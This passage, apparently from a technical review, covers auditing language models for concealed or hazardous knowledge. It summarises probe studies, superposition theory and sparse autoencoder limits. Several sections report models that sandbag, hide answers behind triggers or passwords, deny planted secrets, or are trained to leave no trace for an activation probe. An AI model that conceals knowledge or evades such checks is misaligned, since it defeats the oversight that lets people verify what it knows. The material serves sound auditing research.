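The models in these experiments were trying to answer, but an auditor looking for hazardous knowledge may face a model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test from criminal investigation for such cases. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true one. Dingeto uses a method called the Probe of Internal Recognition to look for a similar difference in a model's activations.

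It works on multiple-choice questions. The auditor first needs some questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. The model reads each question with its options, and the auditor records the vector at the last token of each option. For one question, let *c* be the vector for the correct option and *d* the average of the vectors for the wrong ones. Averaging the difference over *n* questions gives a direction, *w*:

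*w* = (1/*n*) Σ (*c* − *d*)

Subtracting *d* removes whatever the options of a question have in common, such as their subject. What remains is how a correct option typically differs from its decoys. On a new question, the auditor scores each option by multiplying its vector *x* by *w*, number by number, and adding up the products:

score = *x* · *w*

The highest-scoring option is taken to be the one the model recognises. Ten questions were enough to find a direction that worked well in Gemma 2 9B.

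Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. A probe identified the correct option on 70–87% of the questions whose answers the models knew. When they did not know the answer, it did so 28–40% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The probe also worked on models trained to conceal what they knew. It identified the correct option 85% of the time for a model that answered wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and 93% of the time for a model that another team had locked with a password.

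After unlearning, by contrast, the probe identified far fewer correct options. Dingeto applied RMU, a method that pushes activations on the chosen topic away from their usual values, to Gemma 2 9B. The share of correct options that the probe identified fell from 0.85 to 0.39, near the 0.35 for questions the model had never known. When RMU targeted only cybersecurity, the share fell to 0.34 for that subject. It also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 for biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 for chemistry, though the probe still identified more than half of the correct options in both.

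Dingeto uses this contrast to distinguish a model that will not answer from one that cannot, meaning that no prompt, password or trigger brings the answer back while the weights stay fixed. He does not claim that the weights could never relearn the knowledge, and he notes that the probe gives the same result for erased knowledge as for knowledge the model never had. The probe might also fail even if much of the knowledge were still in the weights, because RMU works by disturbing the activations that the probe reads.

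### Secrets and the size of the model

In one test, clever prompting was more effective than reading the activations at uncovering deliberately planted secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. The first gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The second followed an encoded instruction in the prompt but would not reveal what it was. The third answered questions as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender.

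A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and given the results of one technique at a time. Some techniques read the audited model's activations. The logit lens, for example, takes the vector from a middle layer and converts it into the tokens the model would predict if its processing stopped there. Others used only text, for instance by starting the audited model's reply for it or by having it write the user's side of the conversation.

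When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the auditor using these two text-based techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The techniques worked less well on the secret word, whose token training had strongly suppressed. Reading the activations helped less with the instruction and the gender, and hardly at all with the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a request without using its secret, so on many runs the activations contain no trace of it. A method that reads activations can find a fact only if the input makes the model compute something that depends on that fact.

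Secrets that researchers plant in one short round of training may be easier to find than knowledge a developer has made a real effort to suppress. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) therefore studies censored Chinese models, whose secrets the experimenters did not plant.

In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding can still tell, from its outputs alone, that it is hiding something. They made models conceal what they knew about athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy, then asked them for short stories on unrelated themes. A classifier labelled each story as coming from a concealing model or an honest one.

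The classifier's accuracy was about 98% when fine-tuning had produced the concealment, but only 63% when a prompt had. Guessing would score 50%. The fine-tuned models were easy to spot because their writing was less fluent and more repetitive. Ten computer science students reached 70% on the fine-tuned models and 64% on the prompted ones, although they often disagreed about individual stories.

The classifier did no better than chance at detecting prompt-based concealment in models above 70 billion parameters, including GPT-4 and GPT-5, even when its training examples came from the same model. A larger classifier did not help. In six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, prompt-based concealment also became harder to detect as size increased, while fine-tuned concealment remained easy to detect. The evidence supports the claim that a larger model following an instruction to hide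 one topic leaves fewer traces in its writing about other topics. This is narrower than Ashok and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are better at concealing knowledge. They did not test whether the concealed facts were harder to read from the activations.

Dingeto's results suggest that a model's activations may remain informative when its outputs do not. He compared two ways of detecting concealed answers on Gemma 2 9B, one using the model's output probabilities and the other its activations. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random concealed answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. As the model gave its false answers with greater confidence, the output-based detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the activation-based detector's score stayed near 0.95. Dingeto tested only one moderately sized model, so his comparison does not show whether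 the same would hold for the larger models on which Ashok and colleagues' classifier failed.

### What a successful probe may have found

A probe can give the right answer without reading the model's knowledge of the fact. For instance, it may have learned the fact in its own training, and keeping the test questions out of that training does not always prevent this. A probe trained on a question about one spouse could learn the answer to a question about the other, so for marriages Gekhman and colleagues also made sure that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question.

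Dingeto's probe offers stronger evidence on this point. He used ten questions from WMDP, the benchmark of proxies for hazardous knowledge, to find a direction that identified the correct option on 81.5% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A direction that only stored answers to some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would not transfer so well, and ten questions are too few to supply many facts.

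A probe may also find a concealed answer by working backwards from the model's output. On questions with two options, one of Dingeto's probes identified the concealed answer 98.5% of the time. But when a model always lies on such questions, the right answer is whichever one it did not give, and the probe had learned to reverse the lie. When Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones, its accuracy fell to chance. The Probe of Internal Recognition passed the same test on questions with more than two options, where reversing the output would not be enough.

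Alternatively, the probe may detect whatever stands out most in a statement rather than whether it is true. Researchers have raised this objection to probes trained without labels. Comparing options within one question reduces the risk, but the correct option may still look different from the wrong ones. To test this, Dingeto tried to pick the answer from the text of the options alone. For a model that concealed its answers to MMLU questions, this worked 30% of the time, compared with 82% for the probe. For a model trained to conceal its answers to open-ended trivia questions, the text alone reached 68% and the probe 74%, so most of the probe's apparent success on the trivia questions could have come from the wording.

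Cywiński and colleagues found a similar error in their own work. In an earlier draft, they had trained the models for the secret word and the user's gender without any unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the secret word unrealistically easy to read. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. As a control, they also took the same readings from the original models, before training them on any secret. These readings did not help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instruction, because the original model could already decode some of it.

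A probe may detect a real signal that the model does not use. To check this, Dingeto added the direction *w* to the activations at a wrong option. Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The direction therefore influences the answer, but it may be only one of several influences, and Dingeto does not claim that the model needs it.

### What a failed probe leaves open

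Small technical choices can make a probe miss knowledge that a different probe would find. In Gemma 2 9B, Dingeto's probe identified 85% of the concealed answers at layer 24, but it did little better than guessing in the earliest layers and weakened again towards the last ones. Reading the first token of each option instead of the last lowered the 85% figure to 53%. In Gemma 3, a few very large values dominated the activation vector, and the probe's accuracy was only 38.9% before Dingeto rescaled the activations and 73.5% afterwards. An auditor who hadn't tried rescaling might have concluded that Gemma 3 lacked most of the answers.

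A model can also be trained so that a probe fails to detect what it knows. Dingeto trained one to answer correctly when the prompt contained a trigger and wrongly otherwise, while leaving no difference for the probe to detect. With the trigger, the model answered 71% of the questions correctly. Without it, the probe identified the correct option 34% of the time, compared with 31% on questions the model did not know. Three other probes, one of them nonlinear, did no better.

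The knowledge was still there, since the trigger brought it back. Without the trigger, only 11% of the model's answers were correct. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the model must have been using what it knew to avoid the right option. Dingeto had reported that a fixed probe could detect hidden knowledge despite this training, but he had tested the probe on questions he had also used to fit it. On new questions its success rate fell from 68% to 37%, and he withdrew the claim. He recommends the method only for models that nobody has trained to evade it.

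Even without evasion, the result for a single fact is weak evidence. Take Dingeto's figures for Gemma before unlearning, and suppose that the probe picks the right option 85% of the time when the model knows a fact and 35% of the time when it does not. An auditor who starts at even odds and sees the probe fail should still put the chance that the model knows the fact at

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.65) ≈ 19%.

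A success would raise the chance to only 71%. The 85% also applies only to facts that Gemma got right in every ordering of the options. The probe may well miss a larger share of the facts that a model knows less securely, which are the ones an auditor most needs help with.

Averages over many questions are more reliable, but they can hide exceptions. The 95% confidence interval for the score after RMU ran from 0.30 to 0.49. If a score of 0.85 means that the probe can read every fact and 0.35 means that it can read none, then 0.49 would mean that it can still read 28% of them. A stricter reanalysis found no evidence of readable facts, with a score of 0.300 compared with 0.339 for unknown questions. Neither result rules out that a few facts survived.

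### Testing a fact and finding it

Every probe described here scores answers it is given. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model recognised the true answer to 9% of their questions, but they could find this only because they already had the answers and added them to the candidates. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised the models' average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the true answer to the samples, accuracy rose to 32.0%. Knowledge crawling would probably have missed most of these facts, because a crawl lists only what a model produces.

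Dingeto's version for open-ended questions takes its candidate answers from those the model gives with and without pressure to conceal. This works when the model hides an answer it would otherwise give, but it cannot identify an answer that never appears in any sample, even if the model might clearly recognise it.

Sok and colleagues tried to use search to avoid needing an answer key. They started Llama 3.1 8B's answers with each of 36 possible first characters and used the model's confidence to choose among the results. One of the candidates was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but the search gained only about as much as a standard method that tracks several likely answers as the model writes. The model was more confident in the correct beginning than in most of the others, but usually less confident in it than in the wrong one it had originally chosen.

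The logit lens produces tokens directly, so it does not need candidates. But it shows only what is active on one input, and the auditors in Cywiński and colleagues' experiments knew what sort of secret they were looking for. The tokens could also be ambiguous. A related technique sometimes gave words for both genders when applied to a model that knew the user's gender. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, also supply candidates that someone must interpret.

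An auditor who uses a probe to check for a piece of hazardous knowledge must first write down the dangerous answer, or a safer stand-in, along with wrong answers plausible enough to make the test meaningful.

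## Superposition and the difficulty of reading facts from weights

Superposition is the main obstacle to reading a model's facts directly from its weights. An auditor might hope to do this because the weights do not depend on the input, whereas questioning the model or reading its activations requires choosing an input.

### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that a network represents internally. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied features in networks small enough to understand completely, treating each feature as a direction in the space of activations. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore represent more features than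 it has dimensions if their directions overlap a little.

In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct all five. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

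Overlapping directions interfere with each other, so when one feature is present, its neighbours seem slightly present too. A network can filter out small amounts of this interference, and they do little harm if features rarely occur together. Many features in language models are very rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that such models contain information about people of modest prominence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. There are probably more such people than a model has neurons, so many neurons have to respond to several unrelated features. Inspecting neurons one by one therefore doesn't produce a list of features.

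### What a complete list of features would allow

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to show that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. They thought the most promising tool would be the ability to list all the model's features. With such a list, an auditor could make claims about every basic unit of the network's computation, for instance that the network contains no circuit of a certain type. A circuit is a group of connected features that together perform some computation. Because the claim would cover every unit, it could also rule out problems that nobody had thought to look for.

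*Toy Models of Superposition* presents a full list of a model's features as a goal and does not provide one for any language model. It calls any method that could produce such a list a "solution to superposition" and argues that listing the features is equivalent to removing superposition. In a network without superposition, each feature could have its own neuron, so listing the neurons would list the features. Conversely, anyone who knew the directions of all the features could use them to expand the activations into those of a larger network without superposition.

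The paper suggests training models that have no superposition, finding the feature directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combining the two. All three approaches seemed possible for toy models but very difficult for large language models. Removing superposition would probably make a model of a given size much worse. Finding the directions afterwards is hard partly because nobody knows how many there are.

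Even a complete list would not settle every question about absence. Elhage and colleagues expect any model that represents the world to also represent bad behaviour, so they would rather show that a model's deception features are not involved in certain circuits than that it has no such features. The same applies to hazardous knowledge, since a model that recognises and refuses dangerous questions about pathogens must represent the subject in some way.

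### Twenty thousand facts in one matrix

Listing a network's features also does not list the facts it knows. A network may have one feature for France and another for Paris, but its knowledge that Paris is the capital of France depends on the weights that connect them. The simplest model of such weights is an associative memory, a matrix that turns a question vector (the key) into an answer vector (the value). The following example and its arithmetic are illustrative and do not come from a published paper.

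Suppose that a matrix *W* stores 20,000 facts. Each fact has a key *k* and a value *v*, both random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions. The product *vk*ᵀ is a table of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers, in which the entry in row *a* and column *b* is the *a*-th number of *v* times the *b*-th number of *k*. *W* is the sum of the tables for all the facts:

*W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + … + *v*₂₀₀₀₀*k*₂₀₀₀₀ᵀ

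To look up the first fact, one multiplies *W* by its key:

*Wk*₁ = *v*₁ + (*k*₂ · *k*₁)*v*₂ + … + (*k*₂₀₀₀₀ · *k*₁)*v*₂₀₀₀₀

The correct value, *v*₁, comes out at full strength, along with every other value scaled by the overlap between its key and *k*₁. The overlap between two random directions in 1,000 dimensions is typically about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03 in magnitude, and can be positive or negative.

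To find out which answer the matrix has returned, one gives each candidate value *v* the score *v* · *Wk*₁, calculated in the same way as a probe's score. The correct answer scores 1 plus some noise. Every other fact contributes to the noise the product of two small overlaps, one between keys and one between values, which is about 0.001. Because the signs are random, 20,000 of these contributions add up to only about

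√20,000 × 0.001 ≈ 0.14.

The correct answer therefore scores about 1 and an unrelated answer about 0, each give or take 0.14. The highest of the roughly 20,000 unrelated scores will usually be about 0.6. The correct answer scores highest for all but roughly 70 of the 20,000 keys, so the matrix works well as a memory, even though each of its million entries is a sum of 20,000 contributions.

### One matrix, many possible lists

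Could an auditor who had only *W* work out which facts went into it? A matrix with two facts in two dimensions shows the problem. Suppose that the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that each key has itself as its value. The sum of the two products is

1 0
0 1

If we turn both vectors by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and again let each be its own value, the sum is exactly the same matrix. We therefore can't tell from the matrix which pair of facts was stored.

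The larger matrix constrains the list far less, because it has only a million entries, while a list of 20,000 keys and 20,000 values has about 40 million unknown numbers. Infinitely many lists therefore fit *W* exactly, and an auditor needs other information to choose between them.

The keys would help an auditor most. With all the keys and all the possible answers, the auditor could list the contents of the example matrix almost perfectly. In a language model, though, a key is something like the activation vector that the model computes when it reads "the capital of France". The obvious way to get that vector is to run the model on the phrase, but the auditor must first think of the question.

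A key that was never stored also produces a highest-scoring answer, typically with a score of about 0.6, so the auditor must also set a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 would exclude nearly all of these false answers, but also about 8% of the real facts.

### A trace lost in the noise

Suppose someone tries to remove one fact from *W* but only reduces its product in the sum to a fifth of its former strength. The fact's answer now scores about 0.2, give or take 0.14. About 8% of unrelated answers, or some 1,600, score above 0.2 by chance. Anyone who looked up the key and checked the top answers would wrongly conclude that the fact was gone.

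Testing for that one answer is not much better, because a low score does not show that the fact is absent. A score of 0.1 is equally likely whether the fact has a strength of 0.2 or is completely absent, so it does not help an auditor decide between the two. Even a score of 0 is weak evidence. An auditor who started at even odds between those possibilities would still put the probability that a trace remains at about 27%.

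The same trace is easy to detect when averaged over many facts. If someone had weakened 1,000 facts to a strength of 0.2, their average score would be 0.2 with an uncertainty of less than 0.005. The auditor could be sure that traces remained but couldn't say whether any particular fact had left one.

The noise in this example comes entirely from the other facts. An auditor who knew the other 19,999 could subtract their products from *W*, leaving only the trace of the missing fact, if any. Knowing their vectors exactly and their strengths to within 10% would be enough to reduce the noise to about 0.014, far below the trace.

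### Work on factual recall

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) study whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could use this kind of memory. They prove that a matrix with *d*² entries can store a number of facts roughly proportional to *d*². Adding up the products of values and keys, as in the example, achieves this, and a single step of a standard training method produces that sum. They describe the matrix as a superposition of the products.

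Their set-up follows earlier work by Cabannes and colleagues. The version in *A Tale of Tails* (2024) gives each product its own weight in the sum, so the memory learns some facts faster than others. A faint trace like the one in the example could therefore also come from a fact the network had only begun to learn.

Nichani and colleagues also examined a one-layer transformer that had to produce the right answer from a subject and a relation hidden among irrelevant tokens. They prove that it can store the facts either in its attention weights, which move information between tokens, or in its MLP, which processes each token separately. An auditor therefore can't assume that two models store the same facts in the same place.

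The sum of products is not the most efficient way to fill a matrix. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated the largest number of facts, *p*, that any *d* × *d* matrix can store without error when the vectors are random. As *d* grows, the limit approaches

*p* ln *p* = *d*²/2.

For *d* = 1,000, the formula gives about 47,000 facts, although it is exact only for very large matrices. The best matrix stores this many by raising each correct score just above the highest score the wrong answers are likely to reach. This would make an auditor's work harder, because the gap between stored facts and noise in the example largely disappears when the matrix is full.

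These results assume that every fact has a different answer. When many facts share an answer, such as the birthplace of thousands of people born in London, Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity of a simple matrix may fall from about *d*² to as little as *d*. Large language models have many layers and learn their own vectors, so they may store facts in ways this theory does not describe. But the theory shows that a network can recall its facts reliably even when nobody could read them from its weights alone.

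### A limit on how many features a network can compute

Neurons can represent far more features than they can compute. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) note that *n* neurons can represent exponentially many features if few are present at once. They prove that, for certain families of tasks, *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features. For 1,000 neurons, that limit is about 100,000 features, ignoring an unknown constant factor.

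One of Adler and Shavit's tasks is to take *m* yes-or-no inputs and output them in a different order. There are *m*! possible orders, and a network needs different parameters to produce each one. Its parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(*m*!) bits, which is roughly *m* log₂ *m*. If the network has a fixed number of layers, each an *n* × *n* matrix with a fixed number of bits per entry, its total number of bits is proportional to *n*². So *m* log *m* can grow no faster than *n*². They extend the proof to networks that make some mistakes, and to tasks that involve checking whether two inputs are both present.

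The proof only compares the number of possible tasks with the number of possible parameter settings, without examining any particular network. It therefore bounds how many features a network can compute but does not identify which features those are.

The limit also applies only to networks that must be able to perform any task in the family. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct a layer for one fixed task: reporting, for every pair of inputs, whether both are present. If few inputs are present at once, the number of pairs the layer can handle grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of neurons, much faster than *n*²/log *n*. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that the two results are compatible because a network built for one fixed task needs no parameters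 to specify which task to do.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes all these pairs readable, with a small error. Someone who knows the weights can calculate how to read any pair from the layer. A successful reading therefore does not show that the network learned the pair or uses it. This is a problem for anyone trying to list what a model knows, because a network with a million features has about 500 billion pairs, and the model may not use most of those that can be read.

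### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated more directly how much a model can hold. They trained models on artificial facts in the form of triples, so they knew how much information the data contained. They found that models store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter takes up only 8 bits. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The 2-bit figure is for knowledge that the model can also use in other tasks.

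Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that a language model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured capacity using random data, which has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. As they increased the amount of data, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

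The lower figure measures facts that a model can recall and use, while the higher one measures any content it can memorise, whether or not that content has any other use. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the higher figure as a refinement of the lower one and combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

To turn bits into facts, one has to decide how many bits a fact takes. Suppose that the object of each triple is one of a million equally likely candidates. Picking it out takes log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits. A model with 8 billion parameters could then hold

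8,000,000,000 × 2 / 20 = 800 million facts,

or about 1.4 billion at 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a rough ceiling. It leaves out the cost of storing the names of subjects and objects, and the parameters also have to hold grammar, style and skills. At 100 bits per fact, the first figure falls to 160 million. Training matters as well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata.

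Estimates of a model's capacity are far too imprecise to prove that an item as small as a single hazardous procedure is absent. In principle, an auditor who had found enough facts to fill a model completely could conclude that it contained no others. But a procedure that takes 5,000 bits to write down would occupy about one part in three million of an 8-billion-parameter model, and the two measured capacities differ by 80%.

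### When overlapping features can be separated

The strongest reason to think superposition is solvable comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a much smaller set of measurements. This is usually impossible, but it can work if nearly all the numbers are zero. In a network, the list would give the strength of every feature on one input, and the activations would be the measurements.

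If at most *k* of *N* features are present at once, separating them takes on the order of *k* ln(*N*/*k*) dimensions. For a million features with ten present, this is about 115, ignoring the constant factor. A layer with a few thousand dimensions could therefore hold a very large number of features that an auditor could still separate.

The guarantee holds when the auditor searches for the smallest set of features that could have produced the activations. A single linear readout, as used in an ordinary linear probe, needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as *k*². Doubling the number of features present roughly doubles the dimensions needed for the search but nearly quadruples those needed for the linear readout.

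Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share one dimension, the first adding 1 to the activation and the second subtracting 1. A readout that assigns positive activations to the first feature and negative ones to the second is right unless both features are present and cancel out. If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, this readout explains about 99% of the variance in each. The best linear readout explains only 50%, however rare the features are. An auditor using a linear probe might therefore conclude that the network represents these features poorly, when a slightly different readout would recover them almost perfectly.

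However, no reader can recover a distinction that the activations have lost. Shi and colleagues describe three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Each is easy to identify when present alone, but all three at equal strength add up to zero, the same result as when none is present. Compressed sensing excludes such cases by requiring that the directions roughly preserve the length of every sparse combination of features, a condition called restricted isometry. Suitable random directions satisfy it, but the directions in a trained model may not.

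Some evidence suggests that learned directions overlap more than random ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examined 40 published matrices of directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders. Even with the best linear readout, average interference was 0.6% to 20% above the theoretical minimum, which random matrices of the same shape almost reach. This average excess is modest, but every matrix had at least one feature that linear readouts could not recover at a level of activity where all the features in a random matrix were still recoverable.

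The more serious condition for compressed sensing is that the auditor must already know the directions. In a trained model they are unknown, and they are hard to find for the same reason as the keys of *W*, because several sets of directions may explain the same activations. The features are called identifiable when only one set can explain the activations, apart from trivial changes such as reordering.

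Shi and colleagues review several results on when a method can recover the true features from activations. One guarantees that a type of sparse autoencoder will find them if the activations follow a particular statistical model. Another shows that, in the cases analysed, even the best possible autoencoder finds them only if they are extremely sparse. Another method recovers the feature directions under weaker assumptions about their form, but its user must be able to choose the inputs to the function being studied, and an auditor usually works from a sample of activations. To apply any of these guarantees to a language model, someone would have to show that the model meets its assumptions, and recovering features that look meaningful to a person doesn't show this.

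Even if an auditor could separate the features perfectly, the method would find only those that occur in the inputs used. To have a 95% chance of seeing a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, an auditor would need about three million tokens of ordinary text, and many more to estimate the feature's direction. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would require about three billion just to have the same chance of seeing it. Although rare features are easier to separate, they are harder to find, and hazardous knowledge is likely to be rare in ordinary text.

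### How far superposition describes trained models

The toy networks show that superposition can happen. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would apply to real networks.

The usual evidence for superposition in large models is that many neurons respond to unrelated things, but Shi and colleagues consider this weak because it has other possible causes. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, every neuron will respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. In some small models, the random starting weights led several features to settle on the same neuron even when there were enough neurons for each to have its own. People also see patterns that may not matter. One study found coherent themes in the inputs that most strongly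 activated random directions about as often as in those that most strongly activated real neurons.

Measurements of language models give some support for superposition. In a toy model with strong superposition, the error falls in proportion to 1/*m* as the number of dimensions, *m*, increases. Across openly available language models of different widths, the error fell as 1/*m*⁰·⁹¹, which is close to the toy model's prediction. But the researchers looked for overlap only in the final part of each model, which turns activations into token probabilities, and they treated each token as a feature, so the result does not show how the middle layers store facts.

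Researchers also dispute whether networks learn to compute in superposition. In one experiment, a network with 50 neurons appeared to compute a separate function of each of 100 features, because its error was lower than if it had handled 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. A later study traced this advantage to a side effect of the set-up: the target that the network was trained to match mixed the features together. The advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed. A third study also removed the mixing, but changed the training objective to penalise large errors more heavily. The network then spread all 100 features over its 50 neurons, using five to seven neurons for each feature. So whether the same small network uses superposition depends on how it is trained.

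Some features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues cite studies finding that language models represent some quantities along a curve and some concepts in several dimensions. A list of directions might split such a concept into many entries or leave out part of it, even if the auditor had found every direction.

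## Whether extracted lists of internal features are complete

The most ambitious attempts to list a language model's internal features use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small neural network that rewrites each of the model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It learns this list from a large sample of activations and, unlike a probe for a named fact, needs no labelled examples or candidate answers. If the list were complete and someone could say what each direction stood for, it would be the full list of features that Elhage and colleagues hoped for. An auditor who searched it for a concept and found nothing could then conclude that the model had no feature for that concept.

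### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two stages. The encoder takes an activation vector *x* and gives each entry on the list a strength:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

The vector *w*ᵢ and the number *c*ᵢ are learned. Negative results become zero, so most entries can switch off completely. The decoder then multiplies each entry's direction, *d*ᵢ, by its strength and adds up the results, together with a learned constant vector *b*:

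*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the active entries, whose directions have length 1, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries.

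Researchers often call the learned directions "features" because they hope each one will match one of the model's own features. But training optimizes only for accurate reconstruction from a few directions at a time, so researchers need separate evidence of a match.

### Sixty per cent of London's boroughs

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports the best-known large-scale test. The researchers trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released that year. The resulting lists had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. In each, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token. Some entries responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the chemist Rosalind Franklin or errors in computer code.

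To measure coverage, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a phrase naming a concept and took the five entries that responded most strongly to the phrase's last token. They had Claude describe what each entry responded to, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions identified the concept. By this test, the largest SAE had entries for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Claude could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Some of the missing boroughs may have had entries that ranked below the top five or were described poorly, but the researchers conclude that the model contains many more features than they found.

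Whether a concept had an entry depended closely on how often it appeared in the data. The researchers checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. In every SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working entries. The largest SAE had about 12 million working entries, so its threshold was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once per billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working entries.

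Going from 12 million working entries to a billion would multiply the number of entries by about 83. The researchers expect the data needed to grow in the same proportion, and the computation grows with the product of the two, so it would increase nearly 7,000 times.

The other 65% of the entries in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Most were probably useless, but some could represent rare concepts. An entry that becomes active once in 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of not becoming active in such a sample.

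### Longer lists and repeated runs

A longer list contains concepts that a shorter one lacks, but it also divides the same material differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. To separate the two effects, they moved entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If adding an entry improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the information was now counted twice.

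In the SAE with 1,536 entries, 657 entries, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size. The reconstruction error kept falling as the lists grew, from 2.72 for the shortest to 1.14 for the longest, and the last doubling still reduced it by 6%. The shorter lists were therefore incomplete. Stitching cannot show that the longest list was complete, because finding what it lacked would require a still longer list.

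Other entries in the larger SAEs seemed to combine several from the smaller ones. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. For a blue square, the penalty is 2λ if the SAE uses separate entries, but only about 1.4λ if it uses a single "blue square" entry, which points along the diagonal with strength √2. An SAE with enough entries may therefore list every combination of colour and shape instead of the individual colours and shapes.

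Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions learned by the first. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time. However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so its parts are not a complete list either.

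Even SAEs of the same size produce different lists. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights. The paper paired the entries of two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, then counted a pair as shared if the two entries had similar directions in both the encoder and the decoder. For SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries were shared. For smaller SAEs trained on the 160-million-parameter model Pythia, 42% were. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

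Many of the unshared entries had clear meanings. One SAE had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest match in a second SAE, from another run, responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. An auditor who trained only the second SAE might never have found the first concept.

The overlap depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty described above overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of entries active. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with shorter lists had found more than 90% overlap. Longer training increased the overlap, but longer lists reduced it.

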